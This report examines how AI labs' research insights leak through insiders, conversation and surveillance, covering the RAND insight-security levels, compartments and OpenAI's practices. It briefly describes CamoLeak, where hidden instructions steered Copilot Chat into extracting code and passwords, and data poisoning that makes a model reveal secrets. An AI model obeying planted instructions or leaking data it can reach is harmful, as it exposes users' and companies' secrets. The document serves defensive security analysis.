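# Insider threats and physical security in AI research offices

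## What can leak from an AI research office, and how the concern arose

Companies that build large AI systems hold both finished models and the unpublished methods their researchers used to make them. A thief can copy a model only from the computers that store it, but researchers carry the methods in their heads, explain them to colleagues, draw them on whiteboards and sometimes talk about them to friends. Protecting methods therefore requires both computer security and older precautions about what people say outside work, what a passer-by can see through a window, and whom a company lets into its building.

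In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, published Situational Awareness, a series of essays about the future of AI. He wrote that nobody needed a dramatic espionage operation to steal the most important secrets of American AI laboratories: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows".

### Aschenbrenner and his dismissal

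Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19. He did economics research, then worked for a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. After it collapsed in November 2022, he went to OpenAI, where he joined a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told this history to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released on the same day as the essays. By then he was starting an investment firm based on the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do whatever a human brain can do, which may be a reason to discount his urgency a little. Fortune (2025) later found that critics thought his ideas well packaged and well timed but not especially new, while investors credited him with foresight.

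OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 and told its staff that he had leaked information. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at the technology publication The Information, wrote that the company had also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over the same allegation, and that it was not clear what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. He said that when he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time.

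He also connects the dismissal with a 2023 memo in which he told colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders that the company's defences against foreign theft were badly insufficient. After a security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to board members as well, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says OpenAI cited that warning as the reason it fired him rather than reprimanding him again. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois denied the connection, telling the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The Star ran the Times report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

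The two sides contradict each other about the memo, but their only disagreement about the document seems to be whether sending it out counted as a leak. This suggests that OpenAI had no settled rule on what staff could discuss with outsiders, at least for planning papers of this sort.

The same newspaper report described the incident that had alarmed him. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident was a computer break-in, so it does not confirm that information leaks at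 parties or through windows, although the stolen details did come from employees' conversations about their work.

### What he saw and what he inferred

Part of Aschenbrenner's claim is testimony. He reports that people "gabber at parties in SF", that detailed rumours about the laboratories' methods circulate in the city, and that one can look through office windows. He also says that thousands of people across the companies have access to the most important secrets with hardly any background checks. He had worked at one of these companies and knew people at others, so he was well placed to judge. But he names no specific party or building, and no idea that leaked through party talk or an office window. Friends told him one of his more specific stories, that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed nearly every author of Google's Gemini paper with a senior job offer.

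The rest of his argument is inference. That people talk and the glass is clear is a long way from showing that China is collecting what they say. To support that claim, he relies on China's general record of industrial espionage and the criminal case of a Google engineer accused of taking AI code. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads the laboratories' research every night. The most alarming sentence in the essay is a forecast that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

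That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the forecast was right. A secret overheard at dinner, for example, leaves no log entry. Strong Chinese models would not settle the question either, because Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that Chinese companies could build good models from work that Western laboratories had published openly.

None of this rules out the more modest claim that an ordinary person with few resources could pick up valuable ideas if a laboratory took no precautions. Whether that is right depends on how small a valuable idea can be.

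### Two terabytes or two minutes of talk

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a large file. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether someone has written it down, turned it into code or just knows it. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. It covers advances made before and during training, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It also covers techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to turn a raw model into a usable assistant. The term includes methods for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better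 answers from it, but not weights, raw data or knowledge that is already public.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two assets are. Take a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in two bytes, and a description of a training method in 200 English words of about six characters each, spaces included:

- Weights: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes.
- Description: 200 × 6 bytes = 1,200 bytes, or about a kilobyte.

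The weights file is more than a billion times larger than the description. Uploading the weights at 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. Someone could read the description aloud in 80 seconds at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. A visitor could also photograph it or remember it.

Defences that work for weights therefore do little for insights. An earlier RAND study on weights calls for companies, from its second level of protection upwards, to keep them only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Companies can't apply such a rule to what a researcher knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also see no strong relation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's central mechanism, which its inventors published, but which was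 brief enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Some insights are large. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Patel asked why a rival's researchers would not find the decisive idea themselves if it is short enough to write on a napkin. If it instead rests on the intuition of a few gifted people, Patel argued, a spy has nothing to copy, and the rival has to hire those people. Aschenbrenner answered that an advance has layers. The basic approach is "very quick to communicate", but there are also many details that somebody has to get right. The last layer is the practical skill of running very large training jobs, which he expects Chinese engineers to acquire on their own.

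Aschenbrenner said he did not know why those engineers could not work out the basic approach as well, but he offered an example from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and he kept the result unpublished after appeals from his fellow physicist Leo Szilard. German physicists made a faulty measurement, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. One case cannot show how often rivals fail to rediscover something, but it suggests protecting even small facts if a competitor could learn from them which of several plausible routes works, or which one to stop trying.

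According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months in language models developed between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, per year. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year is 10^0.5, or 3.2 times. A rival who obtained two years of such progress could thus get roughly eight to ten times as much out of the same chips. But that estimate covers everything the field learned in two years, and one overheard remark would reveal a small part of it at most.

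The value of stolen material also depends on who receives it. Someone who steals weights can run the model at once if they have the machines. A stolen training recipe, as the RAND team points out, is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without them can still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap. For someone who can carry it out, the recipe may be worth more than any single model, because it improves every later model too. The advantage may last for years, but some insights lose it within weeks, once other people find them or something better comes along.

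Ideas can still be kept secret. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to bet on markets. Several people in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He guesses that only dozens of people at any one laboratory need the key details of a given breakthrough. If he is right, much of the remedy is the need-to-know rule, which means sharing sensitive information only with people whose work requires it.

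### Insiders and low-effort collection

In this report, an insider is anyone with legitimate access through whom information leaves, including employees, contractors and long-term guests. Many insiders mean no harm. A careless insider describes a work problem over dinner or forgets to wipe a whiteboard, and no adversary is involved unless one happens to overhear the conversation or see the board. A manipulated insider answers friendly questions without realising that the other person is asking them to gather information, a technique intelligence services call elicitation. A malicious insider passes on information deliberately, for money, out of conviction or resentment, or because a rival placed them in the job.

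Remedies for one kind of insider threat do not carry over to the others. Training may well make a careless researcher more careful, but it won't stop a thief. Software that flags unusual copying of files may catch the thief, but it won't detect an employee who says too much in conversation. People also move between these groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which an adversary persuades an employee to do a small improper favour, then reveals that it was a serious offence and demands more. Former employees are hard to classify because they lawfully take their knowledge with them and may not realise which parts the company regards as its own.

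Low-effort collection means gathering information by listening, looking or asking, without hacking, a break-in or recruited agents. Examples include eavesdropping from the next table in a café and reading a lit screen from the pavement opposite. The 2023 OpenAI hack was not low-effort collection, and neither is bribing a cleaner. Human intelligence is an overlapping category that covers all collection through people, including elicitation, bribery, coercion, seduction and planted employees. It excludes looking through a window, which involves no human source. The RAND study's main warning concerns human intelligence as a whole, including forms that take an adversary years to prepare. The study therefore supports what Aschenbrenner says about parties more directly than what he says about windows.

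### The RAND study

RAND published the study on 20 July 2026. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt the method of the earlier work on weights to insights. They rank attackers by operational capacity (OC), which is the people, time and money behind an operation, and protection by insight security level (ISL). Each ISL is meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Examples of what the matching protection (ISL) adds |
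|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions on networks and key devices |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also malicious insiders | Formal classification, clean desks, an insider-threat programme, measures against surveillance through windows |
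| 4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Soundproof rooms, rules on foreign travel, exit screening |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with a leading state's resources | Isolated and hardened facilities, government-style vetting, no remote work on insights |

The protection levels are cumulative, and an organisation must also meet a suitable level for the weights themselves. The paper says that levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker each is meant for, or most of that attacker's operations, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of level 5. The framework describes what a company would probably have to do to protect a particular insight against a particular adversary, but it does not recommend which level to choose.

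Given Aschenbrenner's claim, it is odd that the table first lists guarding against surveillance through windows among the additions for insights at level 3, which is designed for adversaries with up to a million dollars. A pedestrian can look through a window for free. The authors stress that the levels are bundles, not a ranking of what to do first, so a company aiming only for level 2 would still be sensible to check its windows.

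The evidence behind the scales comes mainly from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, along with 45-minute interviews with eight experts and a literature search. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten asynchronously through written worksheets. Most worked in security, including four security engineers, four people in security leadership posts and three specialists in attacks through people. The participants included only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist. The group therefore knew a good deal about attackers, but perhaps less about how AI researchers talk informally among themselves.

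The result was a catalogue of 44 attack routes in nine categories. The team took 38 of them from the study on weights and added six for insights:

- elicitation in conversation
- risks from former employees
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing (reading a screen or workspace in person from nearby)
- the poisoning of an AI model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away

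All but the last depend on what people say, remember or leave in view. Participants ranked human intelligence as the top threat and rated it highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. They singled out employees' slips in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

These are expert judgments, not counts of incidents. Each participant marked routes as feasible or not, and the team pooled the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many of the experts thought an attack possible. A vote of twenty people reveals little about how often anyone attempts an attack or how often it works. The paper's examples don't show this either. For surveillance from outside a building, the paper gives the specifications of a long-range microphone and cites a 1980 drug investigation in which agents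 read labels through a telescope. Both show that such surveillance is possible, but neither involves an AI company.

The experts' backgrounds also influenced some of their answers. Participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. The participants strongly agreed on the central points, which were that companies should separate sensitive work into compartments, each with its own access list, and that insiders and human intelligence are primary risks. Agreement among people who disagree about so much else is some evidence for these points, though it would be stronger evidence if the group had included more researchers.

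### What has changed since 2024

Some of what Aschenbrenner described was already changing when he wrote. By July 2024, according to the report that The Star carried, OpenAI and Anthropic were among several companies locking down their technical operations. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Its head of security, Matt Knight, said that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. But by Aschenbrenner's account, Google DeepMind had just rated itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, although that scale measured the protection of weights.

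RAND writes that in 2026 most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower security levels. The caution is justified, since the team collected opinions and literature and did not inspect offices. The statement also covers mainly the ordinary security practice of levels 1 and 2. Only an inspection of a given laboratory can establish whether it has dealt with its windows or prepared its staff for questions at parties.

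Views of how much harm a leak would do have been changing too. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that theft of the company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society, and that any help it might give a bad actor later on was speculative. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting insights as a matter of national security as well as commerce, though they add that sharing some insights widely might benefit society and that which ones to share is highly contested.

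## Deciding what to protect and who may know it

A company has to decide which of its ideas are secret before it can expect anyone to keep quiet about them. AI researchers come from a field that publishes heavily, and they can't reliably guess which recent results their employer would not want a rival to use. The dispute over Aschenbrenner's planning document was partly about this, and OpenAI has since had another such dispute. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information". All three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of which information they were accused of mishandling, according to the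 Journal's article as republished by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Labeling the material, or naming it in a signed agreement, would have left less to argue about.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that each organisation will work out for itself which insights to protect. They set no threshold of value above which an idea deserves secrecy, but they describe six properties that help with that decision.

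### Sorting insights by how they could leak

Four of the properties affect how easily an insight can get out:

- Size: how much someone would have to say, remember or copy.
- Access: how many people need the insight to do their jobs.
- Medium: where it exists, such as in code, documents, slides or people's memories.
- Observability: whether outsiders can detect or infer it from the product.

An insight's transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. An insight is transferable if it also works on other models, hardware or tasks. Its shelf life is how long it stays valuable.

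The table applies these properties to three typical cases. The entries are rough judgments, and a real insight could differ on any row.

| | One-sentence training trick | 50,000-line data pipeline | Feature that customers can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a remark | Too large to remember, so a thief has to copy it | The concept fits in a remark, the method may not |
| Access | A few people, or everyone who runs training | The engineers who build and maintain it | Researchers, plus product, sales and support staff |
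| Medium | Memory, a chat message, a whiteboard, one line of settings | Code repository, documentation, laptops | Design documents, launch material, the product itself |
| Observability | Usually none | Low | High from the day of launch |
| Transferability | Often high | Lower, because it depends on the company's own data and machines | High for the concept |
| Shelf life | Weeks to years | Long for the system, shorter for its parts | Ends at launch for the concept |

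One result published in 2022, for example, fits in a sentence. Developers with a fixed amount of computing power had been making their models too large, and would get better results from smaller models trained on more data. Anyone in the field could act on that. To keep it secret, the discoverers would have had to tell few people and trust them not to repeat it.

Ordinary computer security can do much more for the pipeline, because the company can restrict access to the repository and investigate any bulk copying. But a single decision about which text to filter out can noticeably change the quality of the resulting model. An engineer who tells someone which filter made the difference has revealed the most valuable part of the pipeline without copying any code. It therefore makes sense to classify that finding separately and restrict it more tightly than the surrounding code.

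Keeping a feature secret is mostly useful before launch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Once such models were on sale, outsiders could notice the concept, though not necessarily the training method behind it. The secrecy label for a feature like this needs an end date for the concept and a separate entry for the method. Otherwise staff will still be forbidden to discuss the concept after the company starts advertising it.

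The RAND team chose not to match each type of insight to its own set of controls, because a single insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may exist at once in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. A useful inventory would therefore record every form each insight takes and every place it is kept, including those people forget, such as abandoned code branches, drafts of conference papers, grant applications and chat logs. It should also cover failures, because participants in the study's workshop counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight's value. The story of German physicists and graphite shows why a rival might pay for such knowledge.

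### Labels, lists, codewords and agreements

A sensitivity label on a document or file shows how secret the company wants to keep it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest grades such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with written criteria based on the competitive harm and security risk of disclosure. The grade determines where staff may store the material, who can approve access and how much logging it needs. From ISL3 upwards, the computer's operating system also reads the label and can block the copying of a restricted file to an unapproved folder or a personal cloud account.

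A compartment combines labels, which describe material, with an authorization list, which names the people who may see it. The company records who approved each addition, removal and temporary exception. It also periodically compares the list with the permissions on its computers and doors, because the two tend to differ over time. For example, someone who changed teams in March may still be able to open the old team's folders in October.

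A codeword names a compartment without hinting at its contents. Someone in the lift who overhears that ALPINE is running late learns that something called ALPINE exists, whereas a descriptive project name could have revealed a research direction. The company must also protect the key that matches codewords to contents, since one leaked page of it would reveal what all the codewords stand for.

Compartment-specific non-disclosure agreements give employees clearer notice of their obligations than an ordinary employment contract, whose confidentiality clause covers whatever the company regards as confidential and leaves employees to guess what that includes. A compartment agreement names the codeword, sets out the handling rules and states what happens to someone who passes information to colleagues outside the compartment, so anyone who has signed one can't easily claim not to have known. These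 agreements can't physically prevent disclosure, and the RAND team treats them as an addition to technical controls.

Companies also have to decide where to draw the lines between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing them where access needs or the medium differ, and tightening them around insights that transfer easily or stay valuable for a long time. For example, a company might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, or current capabilities from future research plans. The aim is to limit what one theft can yield and how many people know all of the company's most sensitive work.

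The boundaries between compartments become stricter at higher levels. At ISL2 they depend on managers, who share sensitive results only with the teams that need them and expect a reason before sharing more widely. ISL3 adds codewords, agreements and training, along with software that enforces authorization lists and records what passes between compartments. The study's summary of ISL2 also mentions authorization lists, although its detailed description introduces them only at ISL3. A company can keep a list of names long before it can afford the other ISL3 measures. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over one learns nothing about the others, and no one can open the most sensitive material alone.

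At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment, or to a few closely related ones, and may have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving to another. Different compartments also buy equipment from different suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that compartmentalization is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

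### Dr. Chen's question

The study follows one request through every level. At an imaginary company, the training team has found a recipe that reaches a given capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on another team, which decides what training data to collect next. She needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

Without compartments, Dr. Chen asks a colleague on Slack. The colleague pastes the entire recipe, including its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen saves a copy to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those employees' accounts can get the recipe. The company has no record of who read it and no way to count the copies.

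At ISL2, Dr. Chen can't open the training team's repository. She asks her manager, who asks the training team's lead, and the lead sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Only habit and judgment keep the lead from sending the full recipe. Still, an intruder in her account would find only her own team's material and whatever others had chosen to share with her.

At ISL3 the training team's compartment is called ALPINE and hers is SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE must authorise the exchange. An ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, tags it with its origin, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. One alert means little, but an employee who asked one compartment after another for material would trigger a series of them.

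At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and the people who work there may not discuss it outside their secure area. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary together, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then transfer it on removable media at a fixed handover point, and staff wipe the media afterwards.

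In all three protected versions, she receives much the same short account of how the data mix matters. Much of the improvement in preventing careless leaks therefore comes at ISL2, when somebody asks why she needs the recipe. The higher levels mainly help when people break the rule or an intruder is already inside.

This invented example is convenient because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask, and the answer is easy to separate from the rest of the recipe. In practice, separating it is often harder. The summary may also be an insight that needs its own label, since a competitor would like to know which mix of data makes training cheaper.

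### Thirty holders or a thousand

A simple calculation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. The chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%:

- 1,000 holders: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%
- 30 holders: 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

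These group sizes roughly match Aschenbrenner's guesses about how many people have access and how many need it. The 1% rate is an assumption chosen to make the calculation easy, as nobody has measured the real rate. The results depend heavily on it. At 0.1% a year, the chances fall to 63% for 1,000 holders and 3% for 30.

The chance of a leak also grows with the time a secret must be kept. If thirty people know a secret and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance that it leaks within five years is 78%. Over three months, the chance is about 7%. Short lists therefore work best for insights that only need to stay secret briefly, and an insight that must stay secret for a decade will need other protections as well.

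Compartments can also divide an insight, which helps much more if each part is useless without the others. If the 30 people are split into three groups of ten, and each group knows one essential part, the chance that a given group leaks in a year is 9.6%. The chance that all three do is 0.096³, or less than one in a thousand. This might work for the pipeline, but it won't work for a trick that fits in one sentence.

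The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people leak independently. Colleagues go to the same parties, use the same chat channels and pick up the same habits from their managers. If nobody leaks anything in nine years out of ten, but discipline collapses in the tenth and every holder has a 10% chance of leaking, the average rate per person is still 1% a year. But the yearly chance of at least one leak is now about 10% with 1,000 holders and 9.6% with 30, so cutting the list barely reduces the risk. Where leaks have a common cause, a company gains more by removing that cause than by cutting the list, whether the cause is a compromised channel or a widespread belief among staff that the rules don't apply to them.

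Real offices presumably fall between these cases. A shorter list may also lower the rate itself, since people are likely to be more careful with a secret when they would be one of only 30 suspects.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI provides the best-known example of compartments at an AI company. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had overhauled its security. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had adopted a system of "tenting", in which only employees formally admitted, or "read in", to a project could see its code and data or discuss it.

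One tented project was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry. Staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the policy covered conversations in shared office spaces. The policy restricted speech as well as files, which is necessary when an insight is short enough to pass on in conversation.

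As part of the overhaul, OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, vetted staff more closely, took some systems offline and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval. It hired Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, as chief information security officer. The overhaul began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

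Tenting would not have prevented the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which a customer can collect without knowing anyone at the company. Compartments protect what outsiders cannot observe. They could protect the whole idea of o1 until OpenAI released the model, but only the methods behind it afterwards.

The system annoyed some people inside it. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The complaint seems to be that the compartments were too large. If a tent holds a whole project, its owner must either refuse someone like Dr. Chen or admit her to all of it, which lengthens the list of people who know every secret inside. The same person said that OpenAI had later begun giving more people access to only the particular things they needed. That would be a sensible correction,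 though the whole account comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper.

More recent reporting suggests that a lot of material remained outside the tents. In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning their leaders about security for years. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Much of the code was in one shared repository, and staff could find some research documentation on Slack and GitHub, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which draws on the same story. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains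 neither all its code nor its model weights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

Both accounts can be true. A company may guard a few projects closely and leave everything else open to its engineers. Some of the complaints also date from before ChatGPT and may describe older arrangements. But an open repository is a reasonable choice only if someone has checked it for small insights, which it may contain even if it holds no weights.

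Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published more about its security, but mostly about protecting model weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls under the company's AI Safety Level 3 standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how much data can leave Anthropic's systems at a time. This slows the theft of weights, which are large files, but does not stop someone from leaking a secret that fits in a sentence.

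The requirement that a second person authorize an employee's access to the weights also carries over. Anthropic's earlier statement *Frontier Model Security* described a general version, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and staff ask a coworker for temporary access, giving a reason. Applying this rule to research repositories would keep old permissions from piling up. Anthropic does seem to treat some insights as a separate category. Hindustan Times reported that when the company agreed in October 2026 to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of what it called a high risk of leaks.

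### Too many labels and assistants with too much access

A nervous manager can always justify a stricter label, since nobody gets into trouble for overprotecting a document. If this continues, nearly everything becomes "highly restricted" and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to be careful about. Most employees will then need highly restricted material to do their jobs, so the access lists grow to include most of the company, and whoever approves access stops reading the requests. Staff who see a label on something they have read in a published paper may also reasonably doubt the other labels, including the ones that matter.

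This is an argument about incentives and not a measured result, but some precautions take little effort. A company can require a one-sentence justification for using the top grade, give every label a review date and track the share of documents at each grade. It can also leave published knowledge unlabelled.

Internal AI assistants create a newer problem. Suppose a company gives a coding assistant access to its entire codebase to make it more useful. An engineer outside the ALPINE compartment asks the assistant for a faster way to train a model, and it suggests one based on ALPINE code. The repository's access controls have worked as designed, because the assistant's account has permission to read that code. The engineer may not realise that the suggestion was secret.

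Such an assistant quietly expands the list of 30 in the earlier calculation to include everyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern. One of their examples is CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Attackers could hide instructions in material the assistant would read and use them to extract code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. The case shows that anyone who can steer an assistant can get the data it has access to. But it concerns an outside attacker, so it does not show how often assistants leak secrets between teams in normal use.

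The remedy depends on how the assistant got the information. If it searches documents when someone asks a question, the company can limit the search to documents that person is allowed to open. If the company trained the assistant on the documents, the information is in the model's weights, where permission checks can't separate it out. The company then has to keep restricted material out of the training data or give each compartment its own assistant. At ISL2, the RAND team already calls for a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive insights. The ISL4 ban on outside cloud assistants addresses the risk of sending code to a vendor, but not the risk of an internal assistant that can read too much.

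AI assistants also make it faster to search files that too many employees can open. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device at the company, and according to a court filing described by NDTV, the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The filing, as reported, does not suggest that the tool bypassed any permissions. Wide access used to be less risky because few people had the patience to dig through thousands of files, but an assistant can now do that for them.

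### Safety researchers and the limits of a summary

Safety researchers have a good reason to look across compartments. They study whether a model could deceive its developers or escape their control, and the answer may depend on the model's design, its training data and how the company runs it, each of which could belong to a different team. Korbak and his colleagues said they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new architectures that would make models more capable but harder to understand. Architectures are also among the secrets companies guard most closely.

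One answer is to send safety researchers summaries, as with Dr. Chen. This works if the question is narrow. For example, a careful description may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a training run rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning.

But a summary covers only what someone asked about, and a researcher can't ask about a new design she has never heard of. She also can't check the summary against the original, so she has to trust the judgment of the team whose work she is supposed to examine. And if the danger comes from combining two techniques from different compartments, both teams can write accurate summaries without seeing the problem.

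The alternative is to read a few safety researchers into many compartments and restrict what they take out. At the same assumed 1% rate, adding five researchers to a compartment with 30 holders raises the yearly chance of a leak only from 26% to about 30%. The drawback is that those five people would know secrets from across the company, which compartments exist to prevent, and a spy would gain a lot by becoming one of them. ISL5, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it, rules this out for the most sensitive compartments, so a company at that level would have to make an exception or accept weaker internal scrutiny. After the three dismissals, OpenAI told CBS News that safety work demands a high level of trust because the staff concerned see internal data, according to Inc. Russia.

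On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will examine its models from inside the company. They may see source code, training data and technical documentation when an evaluation requires it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms given by one of the four, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and what readers can verify. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

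A company could apply the rule about removals to its internal summaries with little extra work. The ALPINE researcher who writes to a safety team would state what kind of information she has left out and whether it could change the answer. The safety team would still not see the recipe, but it would know when to insist on access.

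## Preventing leaks in conversation at parties, at conferences and at home

Access lists control who learns an insight at work, but they can't stop those people from talking about it over dinner. A researcher with friends at rival companies has to judge repeatedly what she may tell them, usually without warning and sometimes after a few drinks.

### Why researchers talk

Scientists have resisted secrecy before. Situational Awareness recounts that when Szilard's circle proposed withholding results on nuclear fission, the physicist Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. AI researchers have had only a few years to get used to secrecy, since by the same account they published nearly everything until about 2022. Anyone who trained before then learned to build a reputation by explaining new results to whoever asked.

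People are more likely to reveal a secret when they aren't sure what is secret, and dinners and receptions make them even less careful, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Some people share secrets because they enjoy being the one who knows, or because they want help with a problem or sympathy about a bad manager. Two colleagues who are both entitled to know a secret may also continue the day's conversation about it in a kitchen full of strangers.

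Nobody knows how often leaks in conversation do damage. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the RAND team identifies an espionage case that began at a party. The RAND catalogue includes a real case for the risk from former employees, but none for elicitation. The lack of cases proves little, since the speaker may never find out about a leak, but it is a reason to start with the easy precautions.

### How elicitation works

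The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". Elicitation exploits tendencies that are ordinarily harmless, such as answering truthfully when a question seems honest and wanting to win other people over to our opinion (FBI, 2015).

In the FBI's example, a stranger at a public function complains about his job and asks how satisfied you are with yours. He may already know where you work, even though you have never named your employer, and be looking for an unhappy employee whom he can later persuade to pass on secrets. If so, complaining about your managers gives him the information he wants, even if you refuse to discuss algorithms.

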